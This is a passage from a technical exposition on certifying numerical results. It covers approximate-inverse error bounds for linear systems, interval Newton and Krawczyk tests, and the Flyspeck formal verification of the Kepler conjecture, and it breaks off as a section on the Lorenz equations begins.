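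The residual computed in floating-point arithmetic can be exactly zero when the answer is wrong. Rump (2018), in *Linear Systems in Matlab with Zero Residual*, gives the system with A = [[64919121, −159018721], [41869520.5, −102558961]] and b = (1, 0), for which κ is 8.35 × 10¹⁶. MATLAB's 2012 release returned about (1.06 × 10⁸, 0.43 × 10⁸), roughly half the true solution. Every release from 2008 to 2015 gave a zero residual and no warning. The products in the first equation are near 6.9 × 10¹⁵, where neighbouring doubles are 1 apart, so rounding can hide a discrepancy as large as the right-hand side. For another system, with five equations, the 2012 and 2017 releases return answers that differ in sign from each other in every component. Both answers have a computed residual of zero and are at most about a tenth the size of the true solution.

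A small condition number does not guarantee an accurate answer either. Rump also describes a system of 65 equations with κ = 29.5 whose solution consists entirely of ones. MATLAB's 2012 release returns −93 for one of these entries without a warning, because some intermediate numbers in the elimination become enormous. The residual does show that something is wrong, although Rump writes that it does not. The error is about twelve times as long as the solution, so with κ below 30, the inequality above implies that the residual is at least 40% as long as b.

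Proving an error bound requires the residual and a proved bound on how much A⁻¹ can magnify it. Rump cites strong evidence that reliably bounding ‖A⁻¹‖ takes as much computation as reliably computing A⁻¹, so one may as well compute an approximate inverse and use it directly.

### The approximate-inverse bound

Let R be any matrix that might resemble A⁻¹, and let I be the identity matrix. Multiplying Ae = r by R gives RAe = Rr, and adding e − RAe to both sides gives

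e = Rr + (I − RA)e.

Taking norms, ‖e‖ ≤ ‖Rr‖ + ‖I − RA‖·‖e‖. If ‖I − RA‖ is less than 1, one can collect the terms in ‖e‖ and divide:

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖R(b − Ax̂)‖ / (1 − ‖I − RA‖).

The same condition proves that A is nonsingular, so the system has exactly one solution. If A were singular, some nonzero vector v would satisfy Av = 0. Then (I − RA)v would equal v, and a matrix that leaves a nonzero vector unchanged has norm at least 1.

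In the opening example, suppose that every entry of R is 1% too small, so R = [[9900.99, −9900], [−9900, 9900]]. Then RA = 0.99·I and ‖I − RA‖ = 0.01. For the answer (2, 0), Rr is (−0.99, 0.99), so the error is at most 0.99/(1 − 0.01) = 1. For (1.0001, 1.0001), the error is at most 0.000099/0.99 = 0.0001. Each bound equals the true error. A checker asked to confirm an accuracy of 0.001 therefore rejects the first answer and accepts the second, even though the first has the smaller residual.

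The same numbers prove that (2, 0) is wrong. Because Rr = e − (I − RA)e, the error is at least ‖Rr‖/(1 + ‖I − RA‖) = 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Adding Rr to (2, 0) improves the answer to (1.01, 0.99), and a second correction gives (1.0001, 0.9999). Turing calls residual corrections of this kind very practical, since each round takes only about 2n² multiplications for n equations.

### An inverse from an untrusted source

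The derivation does not depend on how R was computed, so R can serve as the certificate even if an untested program produced it. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-written matrix routines that had passed their tests failed on new inputs. If such a routine produces a bad R, the check may fail, but any bound that passes the check is still correct.

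A checker should judge R by ‖I − RA‖, not by how many of its digits are right. The matrix [[10000, −10000], [−10000, 10000]] differs from the true inverse in only one entry, by one part in ten thousand, but its ‖I − RA‖ is 2, which is too large to give an error bound. The R used above passes even though every entry is wrong by 1%. Rump found a similar case in a three-by-three matrix with κ = 8.64 × 10¹⁷. MATLAB's computed inverse has entries wrong by up to 23% but passes with ‖I − RA‖ = 0.26, while the exact inverse, rounded to the nearest doubles, fails with 23.1.

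Whether the check succeeds can depend on the software that produced R. For the ten-by-ten Hilbert matrix, whose entries are 1/(i + j − 1), the inversion routine MATLAB used between 2013 and 2015 gave an ‖I − RA‖ of about 10⁵, while the 2017 release gives 2 × 10⁻⁴. The entries of both inverses were accurate to about four digits, but a checker would have rejected the first inverse and accepted the second. The choice of routine therefore affects the check's completeness but not its soundness.

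### How rounding can certify a singular matrix

With every quantity computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the bound is only a naive certificate. Take the singular matrix A = [[1, 3], [3, 9]], whose second row is three times its first, and let R = [[400, −133], [100, −33.2]]. The three-digit decimal machine from the first section computes the entries of RA as follows:

- 400·1 − 133·3 = 1, exactly.
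- 400·3 − 133·9 = 1200 − 1197. The machine rounds 1197 to 1200, which leaves 0.
- 100·1 − 33.2·3 = 0.4, exactly.
- 100·3 − 33.2·9 = 300 − 298.8. The machine rounds 298.8 to 299, which leaves 1.

The computed ‖I − RA‖ is 0.4, so the test passes and A appears to be nonsingular. If b = (4, 12), the answer (4, 0) has a residual of zero and a computed error bound of zero. But (1, 1) also solves the system, so A is singular and the error bound is wrong. With outward rounding, 1197 becomes [1190, 1200], the second entry of RA becomes [0, 10], and the upper bound on ‖I − RA‖ is 10, so the checker rejects.

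Outward rounding takes only a few lines of code. Rump's program computes RA − I twice, once with every operation rounded down and once with every operation rounded up, so the two results enclose each entry. It then takes the larger absolute value in each position and adds the entries in each row, rounding up. Writing I − RA instead gives the same absolute values in exact arithmetic, but it can give invalid bounds in this program. Rounding down makes the product RA too small, and subtracting it then makes the difference too large, so the intended lower bound may lie above the true value.

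The rest of the formula needs the same treatment. Computing the residual involves subtracting nearly equal numbers, so the checker has to enclose it. It must round ‖Rr‖ up, the denominator down and the quotient up. Inputs such as 1.0001 have no finite binary expansion, but if the checker encloses the entries of A and b in intervals, the bound holds for every system inside the enclosure, including the intended one.

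No check of this kind protects against a wrong A. Rall (1988), in *Validation of Numerical Computation*, solves eight equations whose matrix is the inverse of the eight-by-eight Hilbert matrix and whose solution is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/8. An ordinary solver returned 0.5625, 0.15, 0.0417 and five more wrong numbers without a warning, while a validated solver enclosed every component to about eleven digits. The ordinary solver's output agrees to ten decimal places with the exact solution of a system in which the fourth diagonal entry is 30,492,000 instead of 304,920,000. Somebody almost certainly left out a zero when typing the matrix, although Rall blames the ordinary method. A validated solver given that matrix would have returned narrow, correct enclosures of the same wrong numbers.

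### Turing's residual check and a proposal from 2026

Turing had much of this in 1948. To judge a "reputed inverse" B, he forms E = I − AB. If E is small, A⁻¹ = B(I + E + E² + …), so the error in B is B(E + E² + …). Computing E takes n³ multiplications. He also gives a way to sharpen B: replacing it by 2B − BAB replaces E by E², so 0.01 becomes 0.0001. (The order of the product matters in practice. Rump warns that I − AB and I − BA can differ drastically in size, and the bound on a solution needs the second.)

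Turing pointed out that this estimate applies to inverses and not to solutions of equations, whose accuracy is hard to determine without inverting the matrix. He saw this as a reason to make inversion the standard procedure. But numerical analysts now have what Rump calls an unwritten rule never to compute an inverse to solve a system, because elimination is faster and more accurate. The approximate-inverse bound fits this rule, since elimination can find x̂ and the inverse is needed only to check it.

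Fountoulakis and colleagues take Turing's residual as the model for one of their design goals, which is to certify the particular answer returned without proving the program behind it correct. With vectors measured by Euclidean length, their bound is

‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ ≤ cond(BA) · ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖ / ‖Bb‖.

This is the condition-number inequality applied to the system BAx = Bb, which has the same solution as Ax = b. If B is close to A⁻¹, then BA is close to I and its condition number is close to 1, so the factor of 40,000 disappears. For the answer (2, 0) and the R used earlier, the right-hand side of the inequality is 1, which is again the exact relative error.

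Unlike the earlier bound, this one does not depend on the scale of B. If B is three times the true inverse of A, then ‖I − BA‖ = 2 and the earlier test fails, but cond(BA) is still 1. The checker has to prove upper bounds on cond(BA) and ‖B(b − Ax̂)‖ and a lower bound on ‖Bb‖, all with rounding included. Bounding cond(BA) is the hard part. The obvious way is to show that ‖I − BA‖ ≤ δ < 1, which implies cond(BA) ≤ (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), but this requires the same condition as the earlier test. Fountoulakis and colleagues describe such checks as a goal for their software, not as a finished tool.

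### Nonlinear equations

For a single equation f(x) = 0, the corresponding check is the interval Newton test, a form of the rewritten Newton step that enclosed √2 in the first section. Let X be an interval, x̃ a point in it, and F′(X) an enclosure of the derivative over X that does not contain zero. Compute

N = x̃ − f(x̃)/F′(X).

By the mean value theorem, any root y in X satisfies f(x̃) = f′(ξ)(x̃ − y) for some ξ in X. Solving for y shows that y lies in N, so if N and X do not overlap, X contains no root. If N lies inside X, then X contains exactly one root. The graph reaches zero before leaving X even at the shallowest slope allowed, and it cannot reach zero twice because the slope never vanishes.

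Suppose a program gives 2.095 as a root of x³ − 2x − 5, with an error of at most 0.005.

1. The interval to test is X = [2.09, 2.10], and f(2.095) = 0.005007375.
2. The derivative, 3x² − 2, lies in [11.1043, 11.23] over X.
3. The quotient lies in [0.000445, 0.000451], rounded outward.
4. Subtracting it from 2.095 gives N = [2.094549, 2.094555].

N lies inside X, so X contains exactly one root, and the check has also narrowed the enclosure to a width of 0.000006. If the program had claimed 2.11 with an error of at most 0.01, N would have been about [2.0945, 2.0949], which does not overlap [2.10, 2.12], so the claim would have been proved false. On the interval [0, 3], the derivative ranges over [−2, 25], which contains zero, so the test does not apply, even though the interval contains the root. The test never succeeds at a double root, such as that of (x − 1)² = 0, because the slope there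 is zero.

With several unknowns, the derivative becomes the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives. A direct version of the test would then require the solution of a linear system with interval coefficients. A test that goes back to Krawczyk avoids this by using an approximate inverse R of the Jacobian. Let X now be a box of possible errors that contains zero, and compute

S = −R·f(x̃) + (I − R·J(x̃ + X))·X.

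If S lies strictly inside X, there is exactly one root in x̃ + X, and it lies in x̃ + S. The linear bound is a special case. For f(x) = Ax − b the Jacobian is A, and −R·f(x̃) is Rr. If the box allows errors up to ρ in every unknown, the test passes whenever ‖Rr‖ + ‖I − RA‖ρ < ρ, that is, whenever ρ exceeds the bound derived earlier. In a nonlinear problem the Jacobian varies more over a larger box, so ρ must be neither too small nor too large. (The radii polynomial method, used for differential equations, finds a suitable ρ from a polynomial inequality.)

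*Certifying Solutions for Numerical Constraints*, by Darulova and Kuncak, presents a library for the programming language Scala that includes both tests. The user solves the equations with any routine, then passes the answer and a tolerance to the checker. For three equations describing the stress on a turbine rotor, the routine returned 1.0000000000018743 for an unknown whose true value is 1. The checker proved that the error was at most 1.881 × 10⁻¹², well below the requested tolerance of 10⁻⁸. The library reports "provably wrong" and "could not verify" as separate failures, so the user knows whether to discard the answer or try a different tolerance.

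S must lie strictly inside X. If R = 0, S equals X for every system and every answer, so a checker that allowed the edges to touch would accept any answer. The pseudocode that Darulova and Kuncak print for systems allows this, although the theorem they cite requires strict containment. Their program computes R itself, so R = 0 should not arise, but a checker that took R from outside and made the same comparison would be unsound.

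Passing the test also proves something only about the equations as written. Rump replaces Emden's equation, a model of a heated metal band, with a system of equations on a grid with 64 by 32 divisions, and verifies that this system has exactly one solution within narrow bounds. The residual divided by the size of the solution was about 4 × 10⁻¹². But the verified solution is lopsided, and theory shows that the original equation has only one nontrivial solution, which is symmetric, so the verified solution does not approximate any solution of the original equation.

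### What the check costs, and where it stops working

A simpler idea is to run elimination in interval arithmetic. Rump tried this on random matrices, which are usually well conditioned. With 60 equations, 96% of the runs failed, and with 70, all of them did. They failed because each step reuses intervals from earlier steps, which multiplies the overestimation. The runs that succeeded took between about 170 and 480 times as long as ordinary elimination.

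Checking afterwards takes much less computation. Gaussian elimination takes about a third as much arithmetic as multiplying two matrices. A verified solve has to compute R and enclose I − RA, which together take as much arithmetic as three matrix products, or four if the coefficients are intervals. It should therefore take nine or twelve times as long as elimination. For 100 to 2,000 equations, Rump measured factors of only 6.4 to 7.7 for ordinary coefficients and 8.2 to 10.4 for intervals, because matrix multiplication runs closer to a processor's peak speed than elimination does. If R is supplied with the answer, the checker avoids the inversion, which is about a third of the work. It can also reuse R and the bound on ‖I − RA‖ for other right-hand sides, each of which takes a few times n² multiplications.

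For a dense linear system, checking an answer takes longer than finding one, unlike for the greatest common divisors in the first section. Checking is still useful because the user doesn't have to trust the solver. Verification also sometimes saves time. On one nonlinear system with 2,000 unknowns, Rump's verified routine took 11% of the time of MATLAB's standard solver and was far more accurate, but he calls this result "by no means typical".

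A condition number of 10ᵏ costs about k of double precision's 16 digits, in a verified solve as in an ordinary one. Rump's tests give the following typical relative errors for the enclosures:

| Condition number | 100 equations | 1,000 equations | 2,000 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.000007 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| 10¹² | 0.0008 | 0.015 | 0.05 |
| 10¹³ | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.08 | no correct digit | failed |

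The approximate-inverse bound can fail suddenly as a matrix grows. Rump fills an n-by-n matrix with the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and chooses b so that the solution is all ones. At n = 9 the condition number is 4.7 × 10¹⁴, and the bound encloses each component to within about 0.16. At n = 10 the condition number is 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and ‖I − RA‖ exceeds 10, so the bound no longer applies. An interval iteration based on Krawczyk's test still succeeds at n = 10, but its enclosure is very wide. Beyond that point, the computation needs more digits, which slows the arithmetic.

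In a large sparse system, nearly all coefficients are zero, but the inverse of the matrix is usually dense, so with 250,000 unknowns R would have more than 60 billion entries. For symmetric matrices with only positive eigenvalues, Rump gives a method that needs no inverse. It proves a lower bound σ on the smallest eigenvalue by factorising the matrix after subtracting a multiple of the identity. The Euclidean length of the error is then at most the length of the residual divided by σ. For one such system with 250,000 unknowns, the verified solve took about four to five times as long as an ordinary one. The general case was still an open problem when *Method for Verifying Solutions of Sparse Linear Systems with General Coefficients* (2024) proposed a method that also avoids the approximate inverse.

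## The Kepler conjecture: a thousand inequalities and their formal check

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid used to stack cannonballs, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It combined about 300 pages of text with three large computations, the hardest of which had to prove about a thousand inequalities. Each inequality has to hold at every point of a region with up to six dimensions, whereas a checker for a linear system only has to bound the distance to a single solution.

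Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, state the conjecture for balls of radius 1, whose centres are at least 2 apart. For every such packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + c·r².

A container of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so the first term corresponds to a density of π/√18. The second term allows for balls that stick out of the container, and it becomes negligible relative to the first as r grows.

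The proof reduces this infinite problem to one ball and its neighbours. In the version that Hales later wrote for formal checking, each neighbour whose centre lies at a distance t between 2 and 2.52 gets the weight (2.52 − t)/0.52. A touching ball has weight 1, and the weight falls to 0 at 2.52. The main task is to show that the weights never add up to more than 12, the total in the cannonball packing, where 12 balls touch each ball. The proof only has to consider arrangements of at most 15 neighbours. Any arrangement with a total above 12 would produce what Hales calls a tame graph, a planar graph that satisfies a long list of conditions. A computer lists all the tame graphs, and linear programming then shows that none of them comes from a real arrangement of balls.

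### Why the referees gave up

Twelve referees reviewed the proof for years, until they "became exhausted and quit", as Hales (2022) recalls in a retrospective, *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. They reported "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness" of the approach but could not certify every step. The full proof nevertheless appeared in 2006.

Hales, Harrison and colleagues explain in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* why the computer code was so hard to review. Hales had written more than 50,000 lines in Java, C++, Mathematica and other languages, and Ferguson had written another 137,000 lines of C, many of them copies of one another. A simplified proof of the four-colour theorem, another computer-assisted result, needed fewer than 3,000 lines. Hales and Ferguson had run their programs thousands of times over four years, and some calculations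 that the text cites by number were hard to find in the published code. They had also optimised the programs heavily, often without comments, to make them fast enough for the computers of the 1990s.

Rounding made the review harder still. The programs used interval arithmetic and set the processor's rounding mode explicitly at least 400 times. Each setting stays in effect until the next change, so a reviewer cannot judge a line of code without knowing what ran before it. If one change is missing, the program may round a lower endpoint up, and the interval may then exclude the true value. Ferguson and Hales had written independent programs and compared them, which would catch many such errors but not one that both had made.

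### Flyspeck's three computations

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to have proof assistants check the whole argument, both text and computations. He called it Flyspeck, which contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "formal proof of Kepler". The Flyspeck team announced the project's completion on 10 August 2014. The proof scripts run to about half a million lines and took an estimated 20 years of work. Most of the project uses the proof assistant HOL Light, but the graph enumeration uses Isabelle.

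| Computation | What it proves | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph enumeration | Every tame graph is on a list of 18,762 | 2 × 10⁹ intermediate and final graphs | A few hours |
| Linear programs | No graph on the list gives a counterexample | 43,078 linear programs | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | Bounds used throughout the proof | Over 23,000 pieces | About 5,000 processor-hours |

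For the graph enumeration, Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote Hales's Java program as logical definitions, proved that it misses no tame graph, and ran it in Isabelle. The program starts from a polygon and repeatedly divides faces, discarding graphs that cannot become tame. Its test for tameness is deliberately approximate. It never discards a tame graph, but it may keep one that is not tame, which only adds a case to refute by linear programming.

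Hales rewrote the mathematics as well. His first attempts to spell out the original text for a proof assistant reached nearly 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a simpler way to divide space into cells, which shortened the text but added cases and made the calculations longer. The list of tame graphs, which an earlier formal check had reduced to 2,771, grew to 18,762.

### Proving an inequality on a box

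Nearly all the nonlinear inequalities have the same form. Given a box, which sets a range for each variable, at every point of the box at least one of the functions f₁, …, f_k must be negative. Six variables are enough because the six edge lengths of a tetrahedron determine its shape. One of the simpler inequalities implies that any six lengths between 2 and 2.52 are the edges of a real tetrahedron. The condition is that a certain polynomial in the squares of the lengths, equal to 144 times the square of the volume, is positive over the whole box.

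Allowing several functions lets the method handle regions that are not boxes. To prove that f is negative on the region where g ≥ 0, one proves that f < 0 or g < 0 at every point of a box containing that region.

In principle, plain interval evaluation and subdivision could prove almost all of these inequalities, but some would need an enormous number of pieces. Flyspeck therefore uses a second-order version of the Taylor form from the first section. For a function g on an interval with midpoint y and half-width w, every value g(x) lies between g(y) − e and g(y) + e, where

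e = |g′(y)|·w + ½·M·w²

and M is an upper bound on |g″| over the interval. The program evaluates g and g′ only at the midpoint, so overestimation can enter only through M, and the factor w² makes its effect small on short intervals. With several variables, e has one first-order term for each variable and one second-order term for each pair.

For example, suppose we want to prove that g(x) = x − arctan x is less than 0.9 on [1, 2]. The true maximum is 0.893, at x = 2. Direct interval evaluation gives an upper bound of 2 − arctan 1, or about 1.215, which is too large to prove the claim. The Taylor bound uses the derivatives g′(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + x²) and g″(x) = 2x/(1 + x²)². On [1, 2] the interval rules give M = 4/4 = 1. The following table rounds every bound up to four decimals.

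| Interval | Upper bound on g(y) | Upper bound on e | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 0.5173 | 0.4712 | 0.9885 |
| [1, 1.5] | 0.3540 | 0.1759 | 0.5299 |
| [1.5, 2] | 0.6984 | 0.2003 | 0.8987 |

The bound for the whole interval is too large, but after one split the bounds for both halves are below 0.9, which proves the claim. Direct evaluation with repeated halving needs six pieces. Hales and colleagues illustrate their method with the same function. Their upper bound on [1, 2] is slightly better, 0.927, because they take M = 0.5 from the exact range of g″, but it is still above 0.9.

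The sign of the derivative gives a shorter proof. The interval rules show that g′ lies between 0.5 and 0.8 on [1, 2], so g is increasing and only its value at x = 2 needs checking. With six variables, a partial derivative of fixed sign reduces the problem to one five-dimensional face of the box.

A few inequalities have the form f ≤ 0 with equality at one corner of the box. No enclosure can prove these at the corner, for the reason given in the section on Muller's recurrence. Flyspeck calculates the value at the corner in exact arithmetic, shows that the partial derivatives near the corner have signs that make f largest there, and uses Taylor bounds on the rest of the box. For example, take x² − x ≤ 0 on [0, 0.5]. The value at 0 is exactly 0. The derivative 2x − 1 is negative on [0, 0.25], so the function decreases from 0 on that interval, and a Taylor bound covers [0.25, 0.5].

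Roland Zumkeller had earlier tried replacing square roots, reciprocals and arctangents with polynomial bounds, then bounding the resulting polynomial from its coefficients in the Bernstein basis. On one six-variable inequality this produced a polynomial with 12,945 terms, which a prototype bounded in about ten minutes. Solovyev and Hales (2013), in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations*, judge that the method works well for polynomials but less well for special functions of many variables. Even so, their Taylor program was faster than an existing Bernstein program on three of four polynomial test problems.

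### Searching fast and replaying slowly

Most of the difficulty lies in finding a good subdivision. Solovyev and Hales leave this to a fast program that proves nothing. At each box it follows these steps:

1. Compute a Taylor bound. If the function is negative on the whole box, record "pass".
2. Otherwise, look for partial derivatives of fixed sign. If there are any, record them and continue on the corresponding face.
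3. Otherwise, look for a variable in which the function is convex. Its maximum then lies at one end of that variable's range, so continue on the two opposite faces.
4. Otherwise, halve the box along its longest side and continue on both halves.

The result is a tree of decisions, which Solovyev and Hales call a solution certificate. If the program skipped the derivative test in the example above, the certificate would be "split, pass, pass". It contains no endpoints because the checker can reconstruct every box by following the splits from the original box. The Mahler-measure paper mentioned in the first section publishes a similar certificate.

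The checker replays the tree inside HOL Light. At each "pass" it proves the Taylor bound as a theorem, and at each split it combines the theorems for the two halves. If rounding leads the search program to wrongly record a "pass" for a box, the checker fails to prove the bound there, so a search error can block the proof but cannot lead to a false theorem.

The search program also looks for the lowest precision at which each step succeeds, because every extra digit slows the checker. In the example, the interval [1.5, 2] needs four decimals. With three, rounding up gives 0.699 + 0.201 = 0.900, which is not less than 0.9.

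When a function is increasing on a box, the program needs to check only the upper face, and it can skip that check if a neighbouring box contains the face. This shortcut could let it accept the false claim that 1 − x² < 0 on [−1, 1]. The function rises on [−1, 0] and falls on [0, 1], so the program could skip the point 0 in each half because the other half contains it, and never find that the value there is 1. Solovyev and Hales avoid this by treating increasing and decreasing functions differently when a derivative may be zero. The formal replay gives further protection because each step can use only theorems that have already been proved.

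### From a floating-point linear program to a proved bound

The conditions on the neighbours of a ball are mostly nonlinear. Flyspeck makes them linear by replacing each nonlinear quantity with a new variable and ignoring how it depends on the others. For example, x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 become x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, where y stands for x². The linear system has no solution, so the original has none either.

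Constants such as π also have to go. Hales and colleagues illustrate this with the system

x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

Replacing each irrational number with a decimal that makes the condition weaker gives x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15 and x + y ≤ 6. If the weaker system has no solution, neither does the original. The procedure also needs upper bounds on the variables, here x ≤ 10 and y ≤ 10.

The standard way to refute such a system is to multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them up until a contradiction appears. Linear programming software finds suitable multipliers, known as a dual solution, but in floating-point arithmetic they are only approximate. In the example, multiplying the first inequality by 1/1.42 and adding the second would cancel y exactly. Suppose that the software returns 0.704225 for this multiplier, and that we round it to 0.704:

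- 0.704 times the first inequality gives 0.704x − 0.99968y ≤ 2.2176.
- Adding x + y ≤ 6 gives 1.704x + 0.00032y ≤ 8.2176.
- Since x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 0, the left-hand side is at least 8.52, which is a contradiction.

Rounding left the term 0.00032y, which we can drop because y ≥ 0. If we round the multiplier to 0.705 instead, the sum is 1.705x − 0.0011y ≤ 8.22075. The leftover term is now negative, but since y ≤ 10, it lowers the left-hand side by at most 0.011. The left-hand side is therefore still at least 8.514, which contradicts the upper bound of 8.22075.

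In general, let the inequalities be Ax ≤ b, and let p be any list of non-negative multipliers. Every solution x must satisfy (pA)·x ≤ p·b. If each variable xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, the left-hand side is at least the sum over all i of min((pA)ᵢlᵢ, (pA)ᵢuᵢ). If that sum exceeds p·b, the system has no solution. Like the approximate inverse in the previous section, p can come from any source.

A checker that dropped small leftover terms would be unsound. For example, the inequalities x − 0.001y ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 have the solution x = 1, y = 1000. If the checker treated 0.001 as a rounding error and removed the term, it would conclude that x ≤ 0 and wrongly report a contradiction.

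Flyspeck makes the repair before the formal check. In the example, its program adds 1.705 times −x ≤ −5, 0.001 times x ≤ 10 and 0.00032 times −y ≤ 0 to the first sum. Both variables then cancel exactly, leaving 0 ≤ −0.2974. Another program multiplies everything by a power of ten, so HOL Light only has to add whole numbers. About half of the graphs need more than one linear program, because the linear conditions alone are too weak to exclude them. For these, the software splits the range of some variable and refutes each case separately.

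*A proof of the dodecahedral conjecture*, on a related packing problem, uses bounds on the variables in the same way to turn a solver's output into a rigorous bound. Steven Obua proved the underlying lemma in Isabelle. Current exact solvers also search in floating-point arithmetic and validate the result in rational arithmetic. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* proves that a floating-point version of the simplex algorithm takes the same steps as the exact one when its precision and tolerances are suitable for the problem.

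### What the formal check cost

Solovyev and Hales counted 985 nonlinear inequalities, which the C++ program could verify in about ten hours. Of these, 683 took less than ten seconds each, and only 74 took more than 100 seconds each. The formal check was far slower because HOL Light derives the result of every addition and multiplication as a theorem, using a few basic rules of inference, instead of using the processor's floating-point operations. It builds the numbers themselves from natural numbers.

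For a sample of 126 easy inequalities, the C++ program took 21 seconds and the formal procedure took about 19 hours, roughly 3,000 times as long. One inequality outside this sample took 8 seconds in C++ and 4 hours and 45 minutes with the formal procedure. Solovyev and Hales estimated that checking everything on one computer would take more than four years.

The final run in July and August 2014 took about 5,000 processor-hours, roughly 500 times the ten hours that the C++ program took. The team had cut the inequalities into more than 23,000 pieces and ran them on 32 cores of Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the calculation finished in less than a week. The factor of 500 is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the machines were different and the early sample contained only easy inequalities without alternatives. Better code also contributed to the difference. Solovyev replaced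 binary digits with digits in a much larger base, which reduces the number of steps in each operation. He also stored addition and multiplication tables as theorems, so that HOL Light could look up results, and cached intermediate results.

According to Hales, most of the computing time is spent on small boxes where a function is almost zero. Proving that the function is negative there requires very narrow bounds, which take many splits to obtain.

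### Errors in the original proof

The most serious error was a gap in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. The 1998 proof simplified certain regions by sliding groups of points until the boundaries became polygons, but it did not account for the possibility that another, hidden point might block the movement. The revision by Hales and colleagues takes about thirteen pages to show that this never happens. They found the gap while preparing a more detailed text, before the formal check of that text was far along.

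Their list of corrections also includes a constant printed as 0.2274 instead of 0.02274, a definition omitted from the published version, and a bound that did not follow from the theorem cited for it. They also corrected errors in the code and the printed inequalities. Over the whole project, the team corrected hundreds of small errors, none of which overturned the theorem.

The formal check of the graph enumeration exposed a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The 1998 calculation had never reached the faulty code, so its output was correct and a test on the original problem would not have revealed the bug. But the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

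Flyspeck does not certify the 1998 proof as a whole. The formal proof uses Marchal's cells and entirely different nonlinear inequalities, so nobody has formally checked the original C++ calculations. Bauer and Nipkow's first formal enumeration of the graphs did check part of the 1998 proof, because it used the original definition of tameness. It confirmed that Hales's list of 5,128 graphs was complete, though many entries were duplicates and some were not tame.

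### What remains trusted

The trusted base excludes most of the software that the project used. The external tools include a linear programming package, Mathematica and custom code in five languages (Hales 2013, *External Tools for the Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*). These programs generate candidate subdivisions and multipliers, which HOL Light then checks.

HOL Light relies on a kernel of a few hundred lines, with ten rules of inference and three axioms. Only the kernel can create theorems, so a bug elsewhere should not produce a false one. Logicians have examined the kernel closely, and there are formal proofs of its correctness. The team also exported the main argument, with the three computations as assumptions, and replayed it in another proof assistant, HOL Zero. Hales and colleagues write that this "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof", but the replay did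 not check the computations.

Joining the parts of the proof adds to the trusted base. The inequalities were proved in many parallel sessions of HOL Light, which cannot pass a theorem from one session to another. The team therefore modified the program to accept a theorem without proof if another session has saved a matching fingerprint of it. The fingerprint is an MD5 hash of the theorem and every definition, type and axiom behind it. An accidental match is extremely unlikely, but a deliberate one is possible. The team used the modified program only to assemble the inequalities.

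The graph enumeration is a larger concern because HOL Light accepts Isabelle's result as an assumption, and someone had to translate the statement of that result by hand. In his retrospective, Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". Isabelle also ran the enumeration as ordinary compiled code instead of deriving each step from its basic rules, so this part relies on Isabelle's code translator and the compiler.

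Finally, a reader has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Kepler conjecture. The team kept it short and avoided the concept of volume by counting sphere centres. They also proved a theorem showing that the symbols have their usual meanings. For example, it shows, with an explicit error bound, that π/4 is the limit of 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …. The formal statement doesn't claim that the cannonball packing is the only densest one, because other packings are equally dense. It also allows the constant c to depend on the packing, though according to an informal calculation from 2017, c = 24,373 works for every packing.

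### Later rechecks

A second run at Radboud University in October 2014 took about 9,370 processor-hours over six days and gave identical results for all the nonlinear inequalities. By Hales's count, at least three groups have checked every part of the proof: the Flyspeck team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. They ran the same proof scripts, so their checks guard against hardware faults and incomplete runs more than against a flaw in HOL Light.

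In unpublished work from 2018, Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison translated the definitions for the graph enumeration into HOL Light, partly automatically. Solovyev's experiments suggested that HOL Light could then check the enumeration in about 3,000 hours, but as of 2022 nobody had completed the check.

No one had substantially shortened the nonlinear computation by then either, although Hales thought it might be made to fit on a laptop. The current program recomputes bounds on second derivatives after every split. The 1998 program reused them, a technique that Hales writes the team dropped "for no good reason". He also suggests checking similar inequalities together, centring the Taylor bound where a function is largest, and using machine learning to find a set of inequalities that is quicker to verify.

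Formal work on sphere packing has since moved to Lean. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, report that an AI system called Gauss completed a Lean proof of the eight-dimensional case in February 2026. That proof uses a specially constructed function, not thousands of boxes, so it does not recheck Hales's computation. Morrison's entry in a list of challenge problems for Lean, *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)*, still had the status "Not yet solved" in June 2026. Separate Lean libraries for interval proofs exist, but Morrison noted that Lean's main mathematical library had no certified interval arithmetic of the kind Flyspeck used.

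## The Lorenz attractor: enclosing solutions of differential equations

Each Kepler inequality concerns an explicit function that a program can evaluate anywhere. A differential equation gives only a rule for how a solution changes, so a program usually has to build the solution step by step, and the error of each step carries over into the next. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a crude model of the atmosphere that became the standard example of chaos:

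x′ = 10(y − x)
y′ = 28x − y − xz
z′ = xy − (8/3)z

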